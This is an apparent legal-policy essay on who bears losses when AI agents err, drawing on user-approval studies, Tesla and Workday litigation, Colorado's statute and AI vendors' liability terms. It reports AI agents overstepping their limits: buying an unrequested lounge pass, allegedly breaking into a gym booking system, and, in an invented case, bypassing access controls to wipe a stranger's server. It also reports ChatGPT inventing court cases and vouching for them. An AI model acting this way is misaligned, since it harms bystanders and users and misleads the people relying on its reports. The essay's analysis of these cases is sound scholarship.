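In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or refused each action individually. Together they approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%), or 32% excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably welcome. Eleven of the 34 approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

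Another group wrote standing rules in advance. Its members mostly chose "ask me" over outright bans such as "never spend money", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

Yan's prompts plainly described each action and its price. A user who approves a clearly described $25 pass should pay for it, even if they regret it. Missing a wrong date in a long confirmation is different, because the user never decided to accept that date.

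Approval means less when the prompts are frequent or hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines more than growing trust.

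Users sometimes get no chance to approve what an agent does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses real failures and finds that in 54 of the 60 cases where users of the more autonomous agents failed to stop a mistake, they had only a late opportunity to do so or none. Users of less autonomous systems often did object, but in 25 of 42 such failures the agent carried on or made things worse.

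The company that designs the approval screen has a lot of influence over whether users catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested three ways of summarising an agent's work with 12 participants, who found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart. A Munich court has held that users' ability to check Google's search summaries does not excuse the company, and a deployer with a confusing approval screen should not be excused on that basis either.

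### The moral crumple zone

People tend to blame the human closest to an accident even when that person controlled very little. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them with the hardest part of the job and few chances to practice it.

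A later example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although its software had failed to classify Herzberg correctly and its engineers had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

Adding an approval button to an AI system costs a travel company almost nothing. The button catches some errors and lets the company blame the consumer for the rest. The consumer is sometimes at fault, though, and a court may have to find both that the consumer was careless and that the company's design made the carelessness more likely.

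### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee settled separately with the victims' side, and the case against Tesla went to trial in Miami.

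In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents (Hanson Bridgett, 2025) and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and done more to make sure they were paying attention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the car can do more than it can.

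Tesla (2025) replied in a motion after the verdict that McGee had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. It argued that he had neither read nor followed the warnings, and that he had admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also objected that the jury had heard Elon Musk's statements about what the cars would be able to do. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

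Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed with other business groups, makes the best case for blaming the driver. The Chamber argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla is paying for adding one safety feature without adding several more. It calls this an "innovation tax" that will discourage useful features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general wants the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would be about $128 million.

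The Chamber's argument is strong on automatic braking, because a driver who is pressing the accelerator has little reason to expect the car to stop. It is weaker on driver monitoring, which exists because some drivers stop paying attention.

*Benavides* suggests that warnings in a manual may not be enough when the product's name and advertising encourage people to relax. It doesn't prove that bold marketing makes a company liable, because the jury didn't explain how much the name or Musk's statements mattered. Still, a travel company that advertises "never check a booking again" shouldn't be able to reduce a refund because the customer didn't check.

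The case also fits Herbosch's distinction. Benavides Leon and Angulo had made no choice about Autopilot. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, Marquette University Law School notes, his 67% share of the blame would have left him with nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who were mostly to blame. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver's side had suffered the injuries and lost the case. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that the driver had been drinking.

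### Lawyers, doctors and the RISE Act

Courts expect more checking from professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and relied on its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

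This is fair, because lawyers can look up a case in a minute or two and clients pay them to do it. Yet professionals also miss errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations. It declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose own lawyers hadn't spotted the fabrications.

Expertise helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent errors, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. It would therefore be reasonable to expect more from a radiologist reading a scan than from a patient using the same tool at home, but not to expect more from a consumer merely because they use agents every day.

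Professionals also differ from consumers in who their mistakes harm. The consumer with the hotel room is both the user and the person who loses money. When a doctor relies on a faulty AI diagnosis, the patient suffers, and the patient is an outsider in Herbosch's sense. Making the professional pay therefore protects someone else, and insurance can usually cover the loss.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect the developers of tools that licensed professionals use. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model, tell professionals about its known limits and failures, and keep this information up to date. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

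The disclosure requirement is a good idea because a doctor can't use a tool carefully without knowing where it fails. But suppose a tool misses a tumour that no careful doctor would have seen either, and the developer could have prevented the error with better training. The doctor wasn't careless and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. A better rule would reduce the developer's share only when the professional ignored a limit that the developer had disclosed.

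### A fitness class in Australia

An Australian user's AI agent allegedly broke into a booking system to take someone else's place in a fitness class. As far as Axios reports, the user hadn't asked it to do anything wrong, but Axios doesn't give the wording of the request or name the agent.

The gym and the person who lost the place had no part in the user's choice to rely on an agent, so that choice is no reason for them to bear the loss. But that doesn't mean the user should pay for all of it. Zhang and Xu argue that an agent's authority comes from its user's, so it can't go beyond what the user's own account allows and doesn't include bypassing security. On that view, "get me into the class" authorised the agent to join the waiting list or watch for cancellations, but couldn't have accidentally authorised it to break in.

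What the user should answer for depends mostly on what they knew and did:

| What the user did | What the user should answer for |
|---|---|
| Asked for a place in the usual way | Giving the place back |
| Learned of the break-in and kept the place | The other person's loss |
| Turned off a safeguard that would have stopped it | Part of the gym's repair costs as well |
| Asked the agent to break in | The whole loss |

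Returning the place isn't a punishment, because it belonged to another person and the user should never have had it. The company that runs the agent, however, should normally pay the gym's repair costs. An ordinary user has no way of knowing that an agent might attack a booking system, whereas the company can block such behaviour for all its users at once.

It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when a user tells an AI system to get a place "whatever it takes." People say this to human assistants without expecting them to break the law. But a court could reasonably decide that a careful user would have added a limit.

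### How much of the $800?

A legislator or card network that wants users to bear some of the losses can charge them a fixed sum, charge them a percentage of the loss, or charge them only when they have been grossly careless. Payment law already uses fixed sums and a test for gross carelessness to limit what consumers lose to card thieves.

In the hotel booking, both the consumer and the travel company need a reason to take care. The consumer's $1.50 review is worth doing only if a failure would cost them at least $375, and the travel company's date check is then worth running only if a failure would cost it at least $500. Those amounts total $875, so no fixed division of the $800 loss makes both of them careful.

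Nobody can tell whether a person who pressed "approve" really looked, so the law can't in practice charge only the consumers who skipped the review. If it instead charged consumers whenever the screen displayed the error, careful people would also pay for errors they missed, and the company would have no reason to prevent those errors.

It would be better to make the review easier. Suppose the travel company puts the requested dates and refund terms next to the booked ones and highlights any difference. The review now takes $0.25 worth of time and still catches 80% of errors. The results for the $800 loss would be:

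| Rule | User pays | Reviews at $1.50? | Reviews at $0.25? | Company runs the date check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25% of the loss | $200 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50% of the loss | $400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whole loss | $800 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gross carelessness only | $0 for an ordinary slip | No | No | Yes |

With the better screen, a $100 charge is enough to make the consumer look, and the company still bears $700. If people caught only 40% of errors with this screen, the charge would have to be at least $125.

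A percentage rises with the price, so people check expensive bookings more carefully. But it can be harsh, since at 25% a mistake over a $5,000 holiday would cost the user $1,250. A fixed sum is easier to understand and protects people from large losses, so it is probably the better choice for consumers. A rule that charges users only for gross carelessness protects them most, but it doesn't discourage ordinary inattention and is likely to cause disputes over what counts as gross.

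Business users can bear more of the loss. A firm that makes 10,000 bookings a year can measure how often the agent fails, train its staff to check, and negotiate the price of the service. Consumers should bear even the $100 only if the screen clearly showed the mistake before the agent paid. If the agent booked the room without giving them a chance to stop it, they should get the whole $800 back, unless they had turned that safeguard off themselves.

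## Dividing the loss when several parties are at fault

Few people will go to court over an $800 hotel room. Larger losses do reach court, and often more than one party has been careless. In an invented case, the travel company's AI agent gets into an unrelated company's server while looking for a cheaper rate and wipes it, which costs that company $100,000. The court finds four parties at fault:

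- The developer (20%) knew from testing that its model sometimes got round access controls, and released it anyway.
- The deployer, which is the travel company (60%), let the agent roam the internet without limits and ignored two alerts.
- The user (10%) switched off a safeguard that kept the agent to well-known booking sites.
- The company that owned the server (10%) had left a known security flaw unrepaired for months.

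This example assumes that the law allows compensation for the whole $100,000 and that nobody can tell whose carelessness destroyed which files. If each party had damaged a different server, each would be liable only for the damage to that server.

### The victim's own fault

Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, so the company can recover at most $90,000. Under strict contributory negligence, a victim who was at all to blame recovers nothing. Only a few American states still apply the strict rule, including Maryland, whose highest court declined to abandon it in 2013. Most states reduce the award but give nothing to victims whose fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

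The strict rule would save three careless parties $90,000 because of one late security update. It would also encourage defendants to search the victim's systems for a lapse, and almost every company has one. The thresholds are less harsh, but the company could recover $51,000 if it were 49% at fault and nothing if it were 51% at fault.

### When one party can't pay

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The developer owes $20,000, the deployer $60,000 and the user $10,000. If the deployer is insolvent, the company collects $30,000 and bears the other $70,000, although it was only 10% at fault.

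Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole $90,000 from any one of the three, and it will probably choose the developer. The developer can then bring a claim for contribution, which lets a party that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. If everyone can pay, the developer gets back $70,000 and ends up paying the same $20,000 as under several liability. The two rules differ in who has to collect from the other parties and who bears the loss when one of them can't pay.

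Some states take a middle course and divide the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Without the deployer, the developer has 20% of the fault and the user and the company have 10% each, so the developer bears half of the missing $60,000 and the other two bear a quarter each.

| | Several liability, everyone can pay | Several liability, deployer insolvent | Joint and several liability, deployer insolvent, company collects from the developer | Deployer insolvent, missing share divided by fault |
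|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $20,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Deployer pays | $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| User pays | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Company bears | $10,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |

The joint and several figures apply before the developer claims contribution from the user, and the amount it can claim depends on the state. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe two California cases from 1983. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the court divided an insolvent party's share between the two solvent defendants in proportion to their fault. Under that approach, the developer would end up paying $60,000 and the user $30,000. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, a victim who was partly at fault also had to bear part of the shortfall, which would produce the figures in the last column of the table. A legislator who wants courts to divide an insolvent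 party's share should therefore specify whether a victim who is partly at fault bears some of it.

The best argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the risk that the deployer is insolvent, and the developer chose to do business with it. The developer can ask to see the deployer's accounts or insist that it carry insurance, whereas the server's owner had no dealings with either company. The developer's carelessness was also necessary for the harm, since repairing the model would have prevented it.

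But the rule can make a party with very little fault pay most of the loss. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a jury found Disney 1% at fault for a collision on one of its rides, the injured woman 14% and her fiancé 85%. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her losses. Florida has since abolished the rule for most negligence cases, so Tesla owed only its own 33% of the compensation in *Benavides*.

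Other states apply joint and several liability only to parties whose share of fault reaches a threshold, such as 51% or, in Pennsylvania, 60%. Either threshold would have protected Disney. In the invented case, only the deployer reaches either one, and it has no money, so the company would get no more than under ordinary several liability.

### Where jurors put the AI system's share

All these sums start from percentages that a judge or jury must choose. People often blame the AI system itself, but a court can't give it a share because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four short stories. The stories were about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan from a chatbot, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

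The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system could not bear fault and divided it again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned some of the apportionment rules and divided the fault a final time, while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. Participants blamed it more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm, as in the data-loss story (37% of answers), than when the deployer had not, as in the weight-loss story (10%).

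Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then moved the AI system's 15% in different ways. For a $100,000 loss under comparative negligence and several liability, their second answers would have these results:

| Victim, deployer and user | Deployer pays | User pays | Victim recovers |
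|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

The participant in the top row gave all of the AI system's share to the deployer. The one in the middle row scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The one in the bottom row moved fault from the deployer to the victim and the user.

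Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame towards the victim or user "blame leakage". Among the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, blame leaked in 73% if the deployer should take the system's whole share, and in 27% if it is acceptable to scale up everyone's share in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence of unfairness, because a juror who scales the shares proportionally hasn't favoured the deployer. Even that figure may be too high, because people sometimes change their minds and the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice.

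The experiment has other limits. Participants read a paragraph about an imaginary case, heard no witnesses and didn't discuss it with other jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree. The stories also had no separate developer, because Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract. The results therefore can't show how a jury would divide the server owner's loss between the developer and the travel company.

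Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. If jurors shifted blame from the deployer to a user with no money, the victim could still collect from the deployer, as long as the deployer was partly at fault. The proposal has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but make exceptions for hazardous waste, and in the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

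Under the proposal, jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. This seldom happened in the last phase, where only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who owed what, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without thresholds. One participant did raise the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which it would owe everything, and explained this by assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe. Real juries may be more strategic. Eli Best and John Donohue's 2012 study of actual verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where that would bar the claim.

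The proposal also goes too far in covering users. In the server case, it would let the company collect $90,000 from a consumer who was 10% at fault. A legislator could avoid this by applying joint and several liability only to businesses.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts have gone further with hiring software than with other AI products in deciding whether a supplier shares liability with the businesses that use its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was turned down every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes. Otherwise,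 an employer that hands its screening to a supplier could leave applicants with nobody to sue over the screening itself.

Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in a work history. Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable under California law if the employer wasn't. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin replied that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. That makes Workday answerable for what its own software did, rather than for a share of the employer's wrong.

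No court has yet found Workday liable, although *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes the case as if one had. The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

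Workday's arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard it can be to establish each party's share. Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions and that each chooses which AI features to switch on and how to configure them. Two companies built the three features in dispute. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

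If Workday is right, a court would have to examine the jobs one by one, and few applicants could afford that. But applicants can't see whether software scored them, while Workday and the employers can keep records that would show whether it did. It would be unfair to let these businesses avoid liability because the applicants lack those records.

Even when two parties are clearly both at fault, the one that pays may be unable to recover part of the loss from the other. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an employer liable under the main federal law against job discrimination had no right to contribution from unions that shared the blame. An employer that pays a rejected applicant under that law would probably have no such right against its software supplier, unless their contract provides one.

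### Colorado's 2026 statute

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault among developers and deployers according to their "relative fault" when someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over a decision that AI or another automated tool materially influenced. The bill replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but not hotel bookings.

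The Colorado statute uses "developer" and "deployer" differently from the way they apply to the travel company. A developer includes any business that sells or licenses the tool, so Workday would be the developer and the employer the deployer. The company that trained a general-purpose model inside the tool also counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the model for that use. The statute exempts companies that didn't actually know their component had ended up in such a tool. This protects them from responsibility for uses they couldn't foresee, but also gives them a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

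If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the supplier 40% at fault and the employer 60%, the supplier owes $40,000 and the employer $60,000. The statute creates no new joint and several liability, so if the supplier is insolvent, the applicant may lose the $40,000 unless other Colorado law lets them collect it from the employer. The statute also doesn't let a court reduce the award for the applicant's own fault where existing law wouldn't.

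The supplier is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the supplier intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If an employer rejects applicants with a tool sold only for planning staff training, the employer alone is liable. Suppliers must tell customers about the tool's intended uses and known limits, and both sides must keep records for at least three years. Those records should make it cheaper to work out who was at fault.

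The statute also restricts indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover another party's loss. It voids such a promise if it covers a party's own discrimination. Otherwise, a large supplier could make every employer promise to pay the supplier's 40%, and the court's division of fault would have no effect. Colorado already had a similar rule for construction contracts, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*.

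The rule has two exceptions. A supplier that met its disclosure duties can still enforce an indemnity if the customer used the tool in a way the supplier never intended or agreed to. Either side can also insure against its share. It is unclear which contract terms the rule voids. The law firm Ogletree reads it as voiding promises to cover a party's own violations, which would still let a supplier promise to repay an employer for the supplier's mistakes. But the text refers to liability from "the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions", which a court could read more broadly.

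### Fault, a fixed split or a first payer

Dividing the loss by fault is the most accurate rule in principle, because parties that did more to cause the loss pay more, but the mock jurors' answers give some reason to doubt its accuracy in practice. When a juror's own answers made one party look worse than another, for instance because only that party could have prevented the harm, the juror gave it at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When the answers put two parties in the same position, the juror gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. People seem to be fairly good at ranking the parties but much worse at choosing the numbers, and a ten-point error in the server case would shift $10,000 from one party to another.

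Hilbert would grade each party by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. This helps rank the parties, since a deployer that sent an agent across the internet without limits made a more specific choice than the developer that trained the model. But these criteria don't determine whether the deployer's share should be 60% or 75%, and Hilbert lists "who owes what share" among the problems still to solve.

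Proving the shares also costs money. If experts charge $30,000 to reconstruct what the agent did, their fee is nearly a third of the server owner's loss and more than 37 times the price of the hotel room. A fixed split, such as the equal split of scam losses between British payment firms, avoids most of this expense. But a careful firm then pays as much as a careless one. If the developer had done nothing wrong in the server case, it would still owe $45,000 under an equal split.

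Another option is to make the deployer pay the victim first and then claim contribution from the others. The companies can agree on their shares in advance and avoid an argument over fault. But this works only if the deployer has money. In the server case, the company would receive these amounts:

| Rule | Everyone can pay | Deployer insolvent | What the company must prove about shares |
|---|---|---|---|
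| Several liability by fault | $90,000 | $30,000 | Every party's share |
| Equal split between developer and deployer | $90,000 | $45,000 | Only its own |
| Deployer pays first | $90,000 | $0 | Only its own |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | Its own, and that the party it sues was at fault |

For small consumer losses, the deployer should pay first, since the sums don't justify an inquiry into fault. For a loss like the server owner's, a better rule would have the deployer pay first and make any other business at fault jointly and severally liable. The owner would turn to the developer only if the deployer couldn't pay, so the developer would have a reason to check the finances of the businesses it supplies. The consumer who switched off the safeguard should owe $10,000 and no part of anyone else's share.

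## Checking contracts, insurance and ability to pay

After a court has divided a loss among several companies, their contracts can change how much each one bears. In the server case, the developer owed $20,000 and the travel company $60,000. If the travel company has promised to cover claims against the developer over the booking service, it must also reimburse the developer for its $20,000. The developer then bears none of the loss, even though it knew its model sometimes bypassed access controls.

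### What the AI companies' terms provide

AI companies generally make users responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make people who use its agents, called Dots, responsible for the agents' actions and purchases. Users must set suitable limits, review what the agents do, and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider. In the case of the hotel room, reporting the error would likely mean requesting a chargeback, which the hotel usually pays for. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make users responsible for "all Actions" and warn them that actions may not work as intended. The digital wallet Link takes a similar position on agents' mistakes.

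The companies also limit what they could owe to a customer who won a claim. The table compares the consumer terms, including OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), with the standard business terms (OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*).

| | OpenAI, consumers | Anthropic, consumers | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the company will pay | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
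| Losses it excludes | Indirect losses and lost profits | All losses, as far as the law allows | Indirect losses and lost profits | Indirect losses, lost profits and lost data |
| Outsiders' claims it will cover for the customer | None | None | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer must cover for it | Those over a business's use | Those over any user's use | Those over the customer's own applications, content or misuse | Those over the customer's inputs or misuse |

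Google's general terms for American users, as they stood in May 2024, set the limit at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was more.

Suppose the consumer booked the $800 room through OpenAI's own app and had paid $20 a month for the past year. The cap would be $240, leaving the consumer at least $560 short. Under Anthropic's terms, the cap would be $120. Someone who used either service for free could recover at most $100, while a customer on a $200-a-month plan with OpenAI would have a cap of $2,400, enough to cover the room. The cap depends on what the customer paid for the AI service, which has little to do with how much damage an agent can do.

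A consumer still needs a valid claim to recover any amount up to these caps. Both companies offer their consumer services "as is", without promising accuracy. OpenAI also requires most disputes to go to individual arbitration, though a consumer can take an $800 claim to a small claims court instead.

A business can end up even worse off. Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for a model, relies on the model's sales forecast and loses $1 million. Either company's terms would cap its liability at $60,000, which is 6% of the loss. If the $1 million is lost profit, the retailer probably gets nothing, because both companies exclude lost profits. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found that OpenAI still excluded indirect losses in August 2026.

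OpenAI lifts both limits for businesses if it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although the law may impose one. OpenAI also accepts no liability to businesses for beta services, which matters because companies often release new agents as previews.

Indemnities rarely help with an agent's wrong actions. If a model produces a picture that infringes copyright, Anthropic will defend a paying business customer and pay the judgment without applying its liability cap. OpenAI makes a similar promise, unless the customer ignored its safety features or should have known the picture was infringing. Neither promise applies if the model wipes a stranger's server. Still, the copyright promises show that developers can accept an uncapped risk when business customers care enough about it, so a large travel company could try to negotiate similar cover for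 wrong bookings.

### When courts refuse these terms

California law, which governs both OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's business terms outside Europe, doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for fraud or deliberate harm. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule also bars caps on damages for deliberate harm, though not for an ordinary breach of contract. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a child who drowned at a summer camp, the court held that an agreement generally can't excuse future gross negligence either. A developer that released a model it knew to be dangerous might therefore lose its cap on damages, but a customer would first have to prove that the developer had been at least grossly negligent.

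California courts can also refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable, which normally requires some unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in what it provides. A consumer who clicked through standard terms can usually show some unfairness in how the contract was made, but it is harder to predict whether a court would find a $100 cap on a free service unfair.

European consumers have more protection, and OpenAI has separate terms for them. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops a business from excluding its duty to provide a service with reasonable care, or from capping its liability for breaching that duty below the price of the service. That minimum would be small for a $20 subscription, but the cap must also be fair. Contracts between British businesses are subject to a looser test of reasonableness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers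 from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, but it doesn't cover the hotel room.

These terms don't bind a bystander, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The server's owner never accepted the developer's cap, so they can claim the full loss.

But an indemnity can still determine who pays in the end. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users promise to cover the company's losses from their use of the service and from the actions the service takes. If a user's agent breaks into a gym's booking system and the gym recovers $20,000 in repair costs from the company, the company could then demand that money from the user, even if the user had only asked for a place in a class. A court might refuse to enforce that promise against a consumer, but a legislator who wants the company to pay should make such promises void.

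Business indemnities raise the same problem. OpenAI's indemnity covers claims about the customer's applications, which would include a travel company's booking agent, and the cap doesn't apply to it. In the server case, the indemnity could make the travel company pay the developer's $20,000. California courts are often reluctant to read a general promise to indemnify as covering the other side's active carelessness, so the outcome would depend on the wording and on what the developer did.

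### Freedom of contract and its limits

Courts have good reason to enforce liability caps between informed companies. A developer doesn't know whether its customer is using a model to write a birthday message or to plan a $50 million Christmas order. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the mill stood idle. An English court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the miller hadn't made clear that a delay would keep the mill shut.

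That rule gives whoever knows how large a loss could be a reason to disclose it. The retailer can check an important forecast, buy insurance or pay the developer for a higher liability cap. If the law banned caps, the developer might have to charge every customer for the risk of a few enormous losses.

The argument is much weaker for a two-person travel agency, which can't negotiate the contract or measure how often the model fails, and may not find better terms elsewhere. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, found in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and only a third covered customers against intellectual property claims.

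Caps also make it harder to get a shared fault repaired. In the earlier example, a faulty update cost 5,000 travel agencies $1,600 each. If each agency pays the developer $200 a year and can recover no more than that, the developer's greatest exposure falls from $8 million to $1 million. That is still more than the $200,000 cost of the repair, but only if more than one agency in five claims. Anthropic's terms, for example, require arbitration and rule out class actions, and few firms would go to arbitration over $200.

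A reasonable compromise is to let large firms agree on any liability cap, except for gross negligence and deliberate harm. A company that lets its agent spend $800 for a consumer shouldn't be able to cap its liability to that consumer below $800, minus any small share that the law leaves with the user. A bystander's rights should never depend on the contract. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a similar limit for laws that give developers immunity in return for safety audits. The immunity would apply only to claims by the businesses and users that chose the product, so outsiders could still sue.

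### A $10 million firm and a $1 billion loss

Even if no contract shifts liability to someone else, assigning it achieves little when the liable party can't pay. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. Because such a firm can't lose more than it has, it also has too little reason to prevent large losses.

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs agents that have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million a year. The firm can lose at most $10 million, or 1% of the harm, so its expected cost is $10,000 a year.

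A precaution that costs $200,000 a year would halve the risk and save society $500,000 a year, so it easily passes the Hand test. Under strict liability, however, it would save the firm only $5,000. The firm would need more than $400 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

Negligence does somewhat better because a careful firm isn't liable. Taking the precaution would save this firm the full $10,000, and a firm with more than $200 million would find it worthwhile. A $10 million firm wouldn't take it under either rule.

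This firm also wouldn't choose to buy enough insurance, because full coverage would cost at least $1 million a year and the firm expects to pay only $10,000 without it. Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose by putting a dangerous activity in a small subsidiary. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

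### Four ways to make sure somebody can pay

A legislator can require insurance, require a minimum amount of capital, make a wealthier company liable as well, or set up a public fund. Under strict liability, these would affect the $200,000 precaution as follows:

| Remedy | What the precaution saves each year | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | No |
| Compulsory insurance with a premium that follows the risk | $500,000 | Yes |
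| Compulsory insurance with a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Minimum capital of $100 million | $50,000 | No |
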